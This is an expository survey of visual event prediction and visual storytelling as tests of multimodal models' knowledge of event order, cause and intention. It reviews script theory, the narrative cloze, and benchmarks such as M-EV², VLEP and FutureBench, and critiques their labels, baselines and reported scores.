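# Visual event prediction and visual storytelling as tests of what multimodal models know about event order and cause

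## What the two tasks ask of a model and how they differ from visual question answering

Visual event prediction and visual storytelling are tasks for multimodal models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. In visual event prediction, a model receives an image or a clip and has to choose or describe an event that comes afterwards. In visual storytelling, it receives several images in order and has to write one connected story about them. Researchers use both tasks to test a model's knowledge of the order in which events tend to happen, what causes them, and what people are trying to do. In visual question answering (VQA), the more familiar test of visual understanding, a model answers questions about a single picture, such as how many candles are on a cake. These questions rarely require such knowledge.

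### Events and the relations between them

An event is something that happens, with participants and a place in time. *EventFormer* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) borrows its definition from research on text and splits each event into a trigger, the word that expresses what happens, and its arguments, the people, objects and places involved. In "the cook cracks an egg", the trigger is "cracks" and the arguments are the cook and the egg. The arguments matter for prediction because the subject can change from one event to the next. After "Mr Bean chases the thief", the continuations "the thief escapes" and "Mr Bean fails to catch the thief" describe the same outcome with different subjects.

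Tao, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MEEL*, name time, cause and intention as three kinds of relation between events. They write the general problem as Eᵗ = M(E, I, R). The model M receives an event E in words, an image I and a relation R, and must return the target event Eᵗ that has that relation to E. In their example, E is a sentence about damaged buildings, R is "cause", and the image points to a hurricane. From the sentence alone, a fire or an earthquake would be just as possible.

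A model can put the events of a birthday party in the right order and still be wrong about why any of them happened. The guests sing before the child blows out the candles, but the singing does not put out the flames. Intention is distinct from both order and cause. The child leans forward in order to blow out the candles, and that remains true even if someone else blows them out first.

### Scripts

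Much of what people know about the order of events concerns familiar situations. In their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson developed the idea of a "script", a stock sequence of actions for such a situation. Their standard example is eating in a restaurant. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) gives a version with four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. The script also has roles (customer, waiter, cook), props (menu, food, bill), starting conditions (the customer is hungry and has money) and results (the customer has less money and is no longer hungry).

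A script lets a reader fill in what a story omits. If John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves, readers will say that he ate the lasagna and that somebody brought him a bill, though the text mentions neither. In another version, from a University of Texas at Austin teaching page, John orders a steak, has forgotten his wallet and has to wash dishes. The story mentions only the departures from routine, and a reader who did not know that diners have to pay could not tell why forgetting a wallet leads to washing dishes.

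Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, describes a script as a causal chain in which each action produces the conditions for the next. In the restaurant script, for example, the customer cannot eat before the food arrives. The chain can branch, since a customer may order from a waiter or pick up a tray in a cafeteria, but the branches meet again at eating and paying, which Schank takes to be the defining parts. The word "restaurant" does not always call for the script, since a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant does not involve ordering or eating a meal.

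Some events don't follow a script, or stored routine. Schank's example is a man who wants to become chief supervisor at a plant and decides to get some arsenic. Readers have no script for this, but they immediately infer from his goal that he intends to poison the current supervisor. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, use scripts for mundane situations and "plans" for novel ones. A good predictor of events would need both, and a test made up of meals and birthdays will mostly test knowledge of scripts.

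Bower and colleagues examined whether people share these routines by asking Stanford students to list, in order, about 20 actions that people generally perform on some familiar occasion. For a restaurant visit, 33 students mentioned actions 730 times in total, and only four were actions that no other student listed. Such agreement makes scripts usable in a test because the question "what comes next?" then has an answer that most people would accept.

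### How text research turned scripts into tests

Early researchers wrote scripts by hand, one situation at a time. In *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, Chambers and Jurafsky (2008) wanted a program to collect similar knowledge from newspapers. To measure what it had learned, they used a test called the narrative cloze. The tester deletes one event from a chain of events that share a participant, and the program has to name the missing event. In their example, from a football report, McCann threw two interceptions, Toledo pulled him aside and told him he would start, and McCann completed his first two passes. If the tester deletes the throw, the program must recover it from the other four events involving McCann (someone pulls him, someone tells him, he starts, he completes).

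The program did this by association. It went through about a million news documents and counted how often two verbs had a participant in common. From the counts it computed pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. The score of a candidate event f is then the sum of its PMI with each known event:

score(f) = PMI(e₁, f) + PMI(e₂, f) + … + PMI(eₙ, f)

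Chambers and Jurafsky ran 740 of these tests, drawn from 69 news stories, with around 9,000 candidate verbs in each. Their system ranked the correct verb 1,160th on average, while a simpler program that counted any two verbs in the same document ranked it 1,826th. They meant the test only for comparing systems and did not claim that people could solve it.

That sum doesn't depend on order, so shuffling the known events leaves every candidate's score unchanged. Chambers and Jurafsky therefore built a separate test for order, in which the program had to distinguish a true chain of events from a randomly reordered copy. It chose correctly 75.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and reached 89.0% on the 24 documents with the most ordered pairs of events. Their work thus measured knowledge of which events belong together separately from knowledge of which comes first, although later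 tests often merged the two.

Granroth-Wilding and Clark (2016), in *What Happens Next?*, turned the cloze into a multiple-choice test. Ranking all possible events becomes unmanageable once "put money in the clubhouse" and "put a robber in jail" count as different events, so they gave the program five candidates. One came from the article. They drew the other four at random from elsewhere, changing the names to fit. Guessing would score 20%. Chambers and Jurafsky's association method scored 30.52%, and the best neural network of 2016 scored 49.57%. Granroth-Wilding and Clark had not yet run a large study with people, so it is hard to know how far that score is below the ceiling.

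Despite the paper's title, the correct answer is the next event in the article, which may not be the next event in time. Granroth-Wilding and Clark note that their models ignore temporal order and could propose "live" as the event after "die" simply because the two words often occur together. Their sample item opens with the death of a man named Giardino, then has him attend a reunion and hold a position, which follows the order of an obituary rather than the order in which the events happened.

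*Critical Confabulation* (2025) still uses the missing-event format. It tested language models on filling gaps in 156 storylines, and few models got more than half right. Scores varied a good deal with the wording of the prompt. Su and colleagues adapted the format to video and removed the answer options. Their model is given a chain of earlier events and must predict the next event's verb, from a vocabulary of 2,284 verbs, and the verb's arguments.

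### The three tasks as input and output

In this section, *I* stands for an image, *q* for a question, *a* for an answer, *e* for an event and *s* for a sentence. A video is treated as a long sequence of images.

- Visual question answering: (I, q) → a
- Visual event prediction: (I₁, …, Iₜ) → e, where e happens after time t
- Visual storytelling: (I₁, …, Iₙ) → (s₁, …, sₙ), where each sentence goes with its image and the sentences together make one story

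In simple visual question answering (VQA), the image contains the evidence for the answer, and the question indicates what to look for. In event prediction, the model sees evidence only up to time t and has to predict what follows from what it knows about the world. In storytelling, the model sees every image it has to write about, but it has to supply the connections between them, and more than one set of connections is acceptable. *Natural Language Generation from Visual Events* (Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle, 2025) defines the story as a fictitious, coherent narrative, so the model is expected to invent. *Visual Storytelling* (Huang, Ferraro and colleagues, 2016), which released the VIST dataset of photo sequences with stories, contrasts a caption that describes people as "sitting next to each other" with a story that describes them as "having a good time".

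For event prediction, a model might see a single photo of a child leaning over a birthday cake with lit candles. For storytelling, it might see the same photo between an earlier one of guests at the door and a later one of torn wrapping paper.

| Task | What the model receives | A good answer | What the answer needs that is not in the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | The cake photo and "What is on the cake?" | "Six lit candles." | Almost nothing beyond the names of things |
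| Event prediction | The cake photo | "She blows out the candles and everyone claps." | The custom of blowing out candles; what the child means to do; how onlookers usually react |
| Storytelling | All three photos, in order | "Ida's friends arrived early. She made a wish and blew out the candles. Then she tore open her presents." | A name; the wish; the blowing and the unwrapping, which no photo shows; the assumption that all three photos come from one party |

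The prediction still depends on the image. If the wicks are smoking, the child has already blown out the candles, and cutting the cake is more likely to come next. The birthday script supplies the order of the steps, but the model needs the picture to work out how far along the party is.

### Where the border blurs

The labels of published datasets do not follow these definitions closely. Many question-answering datasets require reasoning beyond what is visible. Surikuchi and colleagues note that NExT-QA, a set of about 52,000 questions on videos of daily activities, targets causal and temporal reasoning. The questions in VisualCOMET are about what happened before the moment in an image or what will happen after it. The "after" questions are event prediction by the definitions above, but Tao and colleagues classify VisualCOMET as VQA in M-EV², the test set they assembled from existing data.

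A task can also be called prediction when the model does not have to foresee anything. Under "visual event prediction", M-EV² includes a dataset called IgSEG, in which the model reads the story so far, sees an image of what happens next, and writes a sentence for that image. The model needs skill to fit its description to the story, but it has already been shown the event. The storytelling part of M-EV² has nearly the same form, since the model receives earlier sentences and an image and writes the next sentence. A model's "prediction" and "storytelling" scores can therefore come from almost the same exercise. VLEP, a dataset of next-event questions about video, is closer to prediction in the strict sense.

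Checking whether the supplied images show the event in the correct answer is safer than relying on the label. If they do, the item tests perception and description. Otherwise, the model has to infer the event, and we still need to determine what it bases that inference on.

### How testers score the answers

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a short list of answers. It need not write anything, because the tester can compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) does this with a choice between two story endings. The chance level, the score that random guessing would get, is 50% there and 25% for questions with four options, so a score of 55% is poor on the first test and respectable on the second. In an open-ended test, the model writes its own answer, so guessing hardly helps, but a person or a program has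 to judge the answer. In either format, a human baseline, the score people get on the same items, shows how much room a model has to improve.

A text-only baseline is the score a model gets when it sees the words of each item but no pictures. If that score is close to the score with pictures, the pictures contributed little. Surikuchi and colleagues describe this as a common problem and say that models do well on many visual benchmarks mainly through language. The cause is usually a shortcut, a cue that lets a model find the right answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure. The question "What does the girl do after leaning over her birthday cake?" contains such a cue, since anyone can answer it without seeing the pictures.

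For open-ended answers, testers often compare the model's text with a human-written reference. BLEU counts how many of the model's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. METEOR is similar but also gives credit for paraphrases. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so different words with similar meanings can match.

These scores can be very misleading for events. Suppose the reference is "The girl blew out the candles". The answer "The girl set out the candles" shares five of its six words with the reference but describes a different event, one from earlier in the party. "She extinguished every flame" is correct but shares no words with the reference. BERTScore should give the correct answer more credit, but it too compares only text with text and doesn't use the images. Surikuchi and colleagues add that comparison with a reference works poorly for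 creative or narrative writing, because a good story may not resemble any reference.

### Script knowledge and observed order

Script knowledge is knowledge of the usual steps of an activity and their usual order. Observed order is the order of events in the images shown, even if it is unusual. The two agree most of the time, which makes them hard to measure separately.

Suppose 90 of the 100 photo sequences in a test follow the usual order of events. A model that recognises the occasion and gives the usual order, ignoring the particular sequence, will score 90%, while a model that reads the order perfectly will score 100%. On the ten unusual sequences, though, the first model will score 0% and the second 100%. One of these sequences might show a birthday party where the family lit the candles again for a grandmother who came late, so a photo of smoking wicks comes before one of lit candles.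 The first model will put those photos the wrong way round, but this mistake will lower its overall score by only one percentage point.

A text-only baseline does not reveal this. The model in the example uses the pictures only to recognise that the occasion is a birthday party. Its score still falls when the pictures are removed, and that drop could be mistaken for evidence that it was following the events.

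Event prediction has a similar problem. The correct answer in a video test is normally what happened next in that video, and most videos of birthday parties follow the usual script. A model can therefore score well by naming the most likely next step. This is legitimate, since prediction has to draw on knowledge of what usually happens, but a high score is then weak evidence that the model took in the earlier events.

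People make script errors too. Bower and colleagues gave 12 students lists of 12 actions on cards and told them to remember the exact order. In the lists for ordered occasions, such as going to a movie, most actions were in their usual place and a few had been moved. The students later put 50% of the actions in their usual place back in exactly the position they had seen, but only 18% of the moved actions. For occasions with no fixed order, such as the acts in a circus ring, they put 30% of the actions back in the exact position. On average, they placed the moved actions about 48% of the way back toward their usual position.

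If the experiment had included only actions in their usual places, the students would have seemed to remember order much better than they actually did. Their percentages do not carry over to models, because the students worked from memory, whereas a model normally has the images available while it answers. A model's wrong answers should instead be checked for the same lean towards the usual order.

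Students drifted towards the script only when most of the sequence looked normal. In an earlier attempt, Bower and colleagues had scrambled all 12 actions and found no drift. The students explained that they remembered the actions had been "all mixed up", so when they forgot the order they produced another mixed-up one.

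## One test set that compares question answering, prediction and storytelling

In 2024 Tao and colleagues tested six models on visual question answering, prediction and storytelling, using the M-EV² test set. Five of the models, InstructBLIP, Otter, LLaVA-Lora, MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-4-v2, date from 2023. The sixth was their own MEEL, a version of LLaVA trained on event sequences that ChatGPT had written. All six are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Tao and colleagues concluded that every model did worse on prediction than on question answering, and that prediction therefore needs more knowledge and reasoning. Their own figures barely support this conclusion, though it sounds plausible.

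### The nine test sets

M-EV² draws on five older datasets. Four of them have a closed version, in which the model picks one of two options (so chance is 50%), and an open version, in which it writes the answer itself. VIST, the storytelling dataset, has only an open version, which makes nine versions in total.

Three of the datasets count as VQA. *Visual Choice of Plausible Alternatives* (Yeo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced VCOPA, in which each question has a premise picture and two alternative pictures, one of which is the more plausible cause or effect. One premise shows a plane landing, and the possible effects are a plane burning on the ground and a ship burning at sea. Ten volunteers answered 500 such questions. Yeo and colleagues removed the 120 that any volunteer had answered differently from what the question's maker intended, so human agreement on the remaining 380 is perfect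 by construction. Some of these questions depend on order, because both alternatives fit the premise but only one comes after it. M-EV² describes the premise event in words, and apparently the alternatives too.

*Learning Contextual Causality from Time-Consecutive Images* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2020) introduced VisCa, which uses five frames from each of 1,000 YouTube videos. Annotators wrote down events in one frame, then events in the next frame that the first events had caused. In one example, a running dog makes leaves blow around, which is plausible only because the picture shows the dog running on leaves. M-EV² supplies a picture and the first event, and the second event is the answer.

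The third VQA dataset, *VisualCOMET* (2020), uses film stills. Besides the "before" and "after" questions, it also has questions about what the people in the still intend. The annotators who wrote the "before" and "after" answers first watched short clips from before and after the still. This was meant to stop them from writing things that are true of everybody, such as that the person will eventually die.

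IgSEG is the only dataset that M-EV² labels as prediction. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) built it from VIST stories. The model gets the first four sentences of a story and the last photo, and has to write the last sentence. In one story, friends take a gun training class, inspect ammunition and learn to shoot at targets. A program given only the text ended it with "It was a happy day". With the photo, which shows two people holding paper targets, the ending became "We were proud of our hits". Huang and colleagues wanted less generic endings and were not trying to forecast events. Because IgSEG reuses VIST stories, the "prediction" and "storytelling" items in M-EV² come from the same collection.

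### Did the models do worse on prediction?

The table below averages the scores Tao and colleagues report for each dataset. Scores are accuracy in the closed columns and BERTScore in the open and storytelling columns.

| Model | Closed VQA (%) | Closed prediction (%) | Open VQA | Open prediction | Storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 59.8 | 55.1 | 12.6 | 15.9 | 11.3 |
| Otter | 52.8 | 53.2 | 12.3 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
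| LLaVA-Lora | 45.6 | 46.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 52.0 | 49.9 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| MiniGPT-4-v2 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 10.4 |
| MEEL | 68.8 | 66.5 | 26.2 | 19.4 | 25.6 |

Only MiniGPT-4, MiniGPT-4-v2 and MEEL did worse on prediction in both formats. LLaVA-Lora did slightly better on prediction in both, while InstructBLIP and Otter each did better in one format and worse in the other.

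The gaps between each model's VQA and prediction averages on the closed sets are also small for the number of questions. Tao and colleagues do not state the sizes of VCOPA and VisCa, but the VCOPA percentages all fit a set of 330 items and the VisCa percentages a set of 159. If the other two closed sets had about 1,000 items each, sampling error alone could easily produce a gap of 4.5 points. Only InstructBLIP's gap is larger, at 4.7 points.

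InstructBLIP's gap comes entirely from the two causal datasets, where it scored 63.3% and 64.8%. On VisualCOMET it scored 51.3%, below its prediction score. Its training data included existing VQA datasets, so familiarity with this kind of question may explain some of the gap.

Most of the other closed scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they can't show which task is harder. LLaVA-Lora scores below 50% on all four closed sets. The scoring method may have contributed to these scores. If a model did not name an option, the scoring program chose whichever option shared the most words with its reply. A low score could therefore mean that the model did not know the answer or that it did not reply in the expected form.

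MEEL is the only model clearly above chance on every closed set, and its gap is 2.3 points. Even if that gap is real, it may not reflect a need for more knowledge, because wrong options that are easy to rule out raise accuracy on any task. Yeo and colleagues designed the wrong options in VCOPA by hand, while Tao and colleagues retrieved those for the other three datasets automatically.

In the paper's summary table, four of the six models have a higher average on prediction than on VQA, which contradicts the text. But several of those averages do not match the detailed scores. For example, InstructBLIP's VQA average should be 36.2 but is 33.0 in the table. The labels on the two MiniGPT-4 rows also appear to be swapped. With averages recomputed from the detailed scores, five of the six models score lower on prediction than on VQA, which is closer to Tao and colleagues' claim that all of them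 do.

One of these errors affects Tao and colleagues' argument that prediction is the hardest task to learn, which they base on MEEL improving less on it than on the other tasks. The summary table gives MEEL a prediction average of 37.95, only 2.5 points above InstructBLIP, but the detailed scores average 42.96, a lead of 7.5 points. MEEL's lead is still larger on VQA (11.3 points) and storytelling (14.3 points), but the gap between prediction and these tasks is much smaller than in the summary table.

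### What the labels hide

Correct arithmetic would not settle the question, because the labels do not match what the model can see in each dataset.

| Dataset | Label in M-EV² | Event the model must name | Is that event in the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCOPA | VQA | A cause or effect of the event shown | No |
| VisCa | VQA | An effect, taken from the next frame | Not if the picture is the earlier frame |
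| VisualCOMET | VQA | What came before or after, or an intention | No |
| IgSEG | Prediction | The end of the story | Yes |
| VIST | Storytelling | The next part of the story | Yes |

IgSEG still requires some inference, even though the picture shows the ending. Zhou and Long (2023), in *Multimodal Event Transformer for Image-guided Story Ending Generation*, discuss a story about a backyard barbecue whose last picture shows bright lights in a dim room. A good ending mentions that it was very late, which the model has to infer from the lighting in the visible scene. The "effect" questions in VCOPA, like the "after" questions in VisualCOMET, are closer to forecasting, yet they count towards the VQA average.

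Tao and colleagues list the same open question for VisualCOMET, IgSEG and VIST, which asks what happened after a given event "from the picture". The score for an answer counts as VQA, prediction or storytelling depending on which dataset the picture came from. Moving the forward-looking questions into the prediction group might change the result, but the published scores combine "after" questions with "before" questions, and effects with causes.

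The summary averages also mix two scales. InstructBLIP's prediction average of 35.5 is the midpoint between 55.1% accuracy on a two-option test and a BERTScore of 15.9, while its storytelling average of 11.3 is only a BERTScore. Storytelling therefore looks three times as hard as prediction, mainly because it has no two-option test to raise its average. On BERTScore alone, five of the six models did better on storytelling than on open prediction. This doesn't show that storytelling is easier, because the two tasks use different reference sentences and a bland sentence may resemble one set more than the other.

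M-EV² has no text-only baseline either, although most of its questions give the model an event in words. The papers behind the datasets suggest that text alone can account for much of a model's score. On VCOPA, a program that used counts of cause-and-effect phrases from web text chose correctly 56.1% of the time when given human-written descriptions of the pictures, while MiniGPT-4 scored 56.7% on the M-EV² version. On VisCa, Zhang and colleagues' system placed a correct effect among its top ten candidates, out of about 32, 63.1% of the time with visual context and 61.7% without. In *VisualCOMET*, a model picking out true statements from 50 candidates scored 32.0% from the event description alone, 18.2% from the image alone and 37.0% from both.

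Showing systems the final photo, which depicts the answer, helped less than one might expect. On BLEU-1, which counts shared single words, Huang and colleagues' best system scored 22.6 with the photo and 20.3 without it. Two systems designed for text did better without it. These were small systems from 2021 or earlier, and a current model would probably make better use of the pictures. Still, a difference between two M-EV² scores could easily reflect a difference in how much the text reveals about the answer.

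### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fairer test would use the same question and answer options twice and change only how much of the video the model sees. For example, the question could be what a child does to the candles at a birthday party. One clip would run until the candles are out, and the other would stop as the child leans forward. The drop in score from the longer clip to the shorter one would measure how much accuracy the model loses when it has to predict. Each version would also need a text-only baseline and a human baseline, because people also lose accuracy when they cannot see the outcome. Some clips should also show events that unfold in an unusual way.

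*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later study of ordinary human activities. It includes descriptive questions and "anticipation" questions, about what is likely to happen next, for the same pool of first-person videos of sport, cooking and bicycle repair. Every question has five options and appears in two versions, the second of which rewords the wrong options and reorders all five. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly, so guessing would earn about 4%. People scored 84.8% across all question types, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 61.7%. Foss and colleagues report that models fell especially far short of people on anticipation and hypothetical questions.

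This is much better evidence than anything in M-EV² that prediction is hard for models, but it points to a different reason. Foss and colleagues removed every question that a text-only model answered correctly in both versions, about 39% of them. That filter will tend to remove predictions that can be made from script knowledge alone. One remaining question is about which way a person will move next, and the clue is how the hands and the camera are moving. A model that gets it wrong has probably missed something in the clip, and knowing more about how such activities usually go would not help much. The comparison between descriptive and anticipation questions isn't fully matched, since they are about different moments.

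*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found a small average gap. Its 11 models correctly answered 54.3% of perception questions and 50.2% of anticipation questions about physical scenes. The gap was 15.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 1.0 point for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o did slightly better on anticipation (60.1% against 58.9%). However, the scenes differ between the two categories, and the "perception" questions include reasoning about optics and mechanics, which may be as hard as forecasting. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) also tests both perception and prediction, but its predictions concern how a change would alter the layout of a scene. The best of its 21 models scored 58.0% overall, and people scored 87.2%.

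*Predict, Then Retrieve* (2026) isolates the effect of forecasting errors more directly. A system is given the beginning of a video and must find other videos or images that show the later state of some object. When the researchers supplied the true later state, the search worked well, almost regardless of how far ahead that state was. It worked much worse with a predicted state, even when a large multimodal model made the prediction from the video. The search task is the same in both cases, so the drop comes from the forecast. This result is about object states and may not carry over to predicting what people do next.

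None of these designs shows whether a wrong forecast comes from poor script knowledge or from misreading the clip. *When Perception Collides with Priors* (2026) uses a method that could be adapted to separate the two. Its videos depart from the normal course of events, and its questions give the beginning and end and ask about the middle. The questions come in two versions with the same options but different correct answers. One version asks what happens in the video, and the other asks what would happen according to common sense. For prediction, the clip would have to contain a clue that something unusual is about to happen, such as a guest reaching over to pinch out the candles before the child can blow. A model with good script knowledge that misses the clue would answer the common-sense question correctly and get the question about the clip wrong.

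## Tests that ask what happens next

Four tests of event prediction differ mainly in how freely the model can answer. A model chooses between two sentences in VLEP and among four options in FutureBench. In AVEP it names the next event itself, using a long list of verbs, and in TwiFF-Bench it writes an answer in its own words. Freer answers are harder to grade because most clips could continue in several ways.

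### VLEP: choosing between two futures

*What is More Likely to Happen Next?* (Lei, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduced VLEP (Video-and-Language Event Prediction), a dataset of 28,726 examples from 10,234 clips of TV series and YouTube vlogs. The model gets a piece of video averaging about six seconds, along with its dialogue, and picks the more likely of two sentences describing what might follow. In one example, the detective Beckett either takes a phone and reads the text message on it, or hands the phone to Dean, a suspect. The first is more likely because the phone is evidence, which detectives do not usually give to suspects.

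The right answer in VLEP is the one that people find more likely, whether or not it happened in the episode. A writer chose an event in a longer clip and wrote two continuations, one more than 50% likely and one less than 50% likely. Three other people then ranked the two, and Lei and colleagues kept the example only if at least three of the four people, including the writer, agreed. They also left out instructional and routine videos because people in them follow rigid steps that make the future much easier to predict. VLEP therefore depends more on knowledge of how people treat one another than on scripts such as recipes.

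In the first round, writers often made the unlikely event a negation ("Amy says nothing at all to her friends") or something rude, such as Chandler punching Joey in the face. These patterns let a language model choose correctly 75.3% of the time by reading the two options without the clip.

In the second round, a model checked each pair as the writer submitted it. If it gave the likely event a probability more than 0.1 above that of the unlikely one, the writer had to rewrite the unlikely event, at most twice. This reduced the share of such easy pairs from 59% to 31%. Half of the final dataset comes from these two rounds. For the other half, a program took the likely event from one clip and used it as the unlikely event for another. Each of these events is a right answer once and a wrong answer once, so a model can't tell which it is from the event's wording alone.

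| What the solver gets besides the two options | Lei and colleagues' model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.1 | Not tested |
| Video | 59.0 | Not tested |
| Dialogue | 66.6 | 76.3 |
| Video and dialogue | 67.5 | 90.5 |

Adding the video to the dialogue raised people's score by 14 points and the model's by less than one. Nearly all of the model's improvement over its score with only the answer options came from the dialogue. On the first-round items, it scored higher without the video (74.2%) than with it (70.6%). The human score is based on a majority vote of ten people on each of 400 examples, so one person alone would probably score somewhat lower.

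Later systems made modest progress. *Language Models with Image Descriptors are Strong Few-Shot Video-Language Learners* (2022) gave a language model ten worked examples and had it write its own prediction. A program then picked whichever of the two options was closer to that prediction. This method beat MERLOT, a video model fully trained on the task, by about 4 points. *REVEAL* (2025) reached 73.5% after training on VLEP, 17 points below people. None of the 2026 studies discussed below reports a VLEP score, so the test is now mostly of historical interest.

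Another limitation of VLEP is that it supplies only one earlier event as context, as Su and colleagues point out in *EventFormer*. A model that can't follow a sequence of events could therefore still do well on the test.

### FutureBench: filling the gap before a known ending

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Video Reasoning via Next-Event Prediction*, built FutureBench with much less human writing. They made each item in four steps:

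1. A vision-language model describes the whole video in words, and a language model divides the description into scenes.
2. A language model looks for a point where the earlier scenes give good reason to expect the later ones. The video up to that point is what the tested model will see.
3. GPT-4 reads the descriptions of all the scenes, without seeing the video, and writes a question with one right and three wrong answers.
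4. People discard items with implausible wrong answers and items that a single frame would answer, and they correct smaller faults in the rest.

This produced 1,056 items with four options each, so chance accuracy is 25%. In the basic form, the model watches the beginning of the video, reads a description of the last scene, which Wang and colleagues call the anchor, and chooses the events in between. One event is missing in 173 items ("1-hop"), two in 193 ("2-hop") and three in 201 ("3-hop"). The other 489 are "interpolation" items, which describe several later scenes and leave gaps between them.

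Here is a made-up 2-hop item that follows the template Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4. The clip shows guests singing to a child who sits behind a cake with lit candles. The question gives three future events: "1. [?] 2. [?] 3. The children eat the cake." The options are:

- A. The child blows out the candles. Her father cuts the cake.
- B. Her father cuts the cake. The child blows out the candles.
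- C. The guests sing to the child. Her father cuts the cake.
- D. The child blows out the candles. She opens her presents.

A is right. B has the right events in the wrong order, a method suggested in the template for making items harder. C includes something that has already happened in the clip, another kind of wrong answer Wang and colleagues use. D would be normal at a party, except that the children eat the cake without anyone cutting it first.

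Someone who has not seen the clip can reject B from the birthday script and D from the anchor. They need the pictures to reject C, because the pictures show that the singing has already started. But a model could learn that from a frame or two and take the rest from the script.

Models do make mistakes like C. *VepAgent* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a cooking example in which Qwen3-VL-4B recognised the kind of scene but predicted that the cook would add the meat, although the clip had already shown the cook adding it. In another example, someone is buttering bread, and the right continuation depends on noticing that one slice still has no butter. A model that uses only the answer options predicts that cooking comes next.

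### Scores on FutureBench

*Video-CoE* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models zero-shot, meaning without training on the task. *Imagine Before You Predict* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated most of these scores and added models from 2026. Every model in the table was given 32 frames of each clip, and the scores are percentages.

| Model and year | 1-hop | 2-hop | 3-hop | Interpolation | Overall |
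|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B (2025) | 59.0 | 59.6 | 50.5 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 59.6 | 57.3 | 62.6 | 55.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 55.5 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 53.2 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 61.9 | 61.7 | 72.1 | 51.6 | 59.0 |
| VideoAuto-R1 (2026) | 63.6 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 59.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (2025) | 65.3 | 70.5 | 76.1 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| Video-o3 (2026) | 68.2 | 73.6 | 63.2 | 69.7 | 68.9 |

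VideoAuto-R1 and Video-o3 are small models with extra training in general video reasoning. The newest commercial model in these comparisons is GPT-5. Even Chen and colleagues' paper from October 2026 compares its system only with models from 2025 or earlier, so it is unknown how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o, which is surprising for a newer and generally stronger model. The difference of 1.1 points is well within sampling error, but a clear improvement would have been visible. Perhaps 32 still frames often miss the detail that decides the answer, or many items have a disputable answer key. GPT-4 wrote the questions from machine-made descriptions, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be less accurate than human ones. Disputable keys can't be the whole explanation, though, because models trained specifically on event prediction have reached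 85.4%. Some of that gain might come from learning how GPT-4 tends to write correct answers.

Wang and colleagues report a text-only baseline but no human one. OpenAI's o4-mini, a strong reasoning model from 2025, read the questions and options without the video and scored 32.0%. That is only 7 points above chance, so the answers are much harder to guess from the wording than they were in VLEP's first round. Wang and colleagues did not also test o4-mini with the video, so the gap between its 32.0% and GPT-4o's 59.0% combines the effect of the pictures with the difference between the two models.

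In *Video-CoE*, Su and colleagues nevertheless argue that models rely too much on the options. In the reasoning they examined, models usually described the clip in general terms, went through the options one by one, and picked the most closely related. They also measured attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the model's processing, and found that much less of it went to the pictures than to the text. But attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a model relies on, and o4-mini's low score makes it unlikely that a model could reach 60% from the options alone.

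The two findings are compatible if models use the pictures only to recognise the activity and roughly how far it has progressed. That can be enough to reject many options without following the events in detail. When Su and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe the video in detail first, its score fell from 52.9% to 45.7%.

### Why three missing events are not harder than one

Seven of the ten general models in *Video-CoE* scored higher on items with three missing events (3-hop) than on items with one (1-hop), although Wang and colleagues had expected items to become much harder as more events went missing. GPT-4o scored 61.9%, 61.7% and 72.1% with one, two and three missing events, and GLM-4.1V-9B rose from 29.9% with one to 52.2% with three. MiMo-VL-7B was among the three models that did worse with three.

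Chance explains some of this. With fewer than about 200 items in each group, sampling error is an unlikely explanation only for differences of roughly 10 points or more, and GPT-4o's rise is only just that large. But sampling error does not explain why the expected steep fall is missing. If GPT-4o had to name each event itself, with an independent 62% chance of getting each one right, it would get three in a row right only 24% of the time.

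The multiple-choice format is probably the main reason. A model only has to find something wrong with each of the other options, without producing the three events itself, and a longer option gives it more chances to find an error. Suppose a model detects a wrong event 30% of the time. It will then detect at least one error in an option with three wrong events 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). This advantage shrinks if the wrong options differ from the right one in only one event.

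Longer options also have an internal order. A model can use script knowledge to reject "her father cuts the cake, then the child blows out the candles" without looking at the clip, because the candles are usually blown out before the cake is cut. A 1-hop option contains only one event, so a model can't reject it this way.

Wang and colleagues could check this by reporting o4-mini's text-only score separately for each number of missing events, but they report only the overall score. If the score rises with the number of missing events, longer options reveal more about the correct answer. The groups also use different videos, with YouTube supplying 48% of the 1-hop items and 37% of the 2-hop items. A proper comparison would use the same clip and ending each time and vary only the number of missing events.

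Interpolation items are harder for most models, even though the question reveals more of the future, because their template required GPT-4 to build the options from scenes in the hidden part of the same video. A wrong answer therefore often consists of events that do happen in the video, but in the wrong places. A model can't reject such an answer by spotting an event that doesn't belong in the video. It has to work out where each event goes between the scenes it has been given, which is closer to ordering than to forecasting. These items make up 46% of FutureBench, so the overall score depends heavily on a task that differs from predicting the next event.

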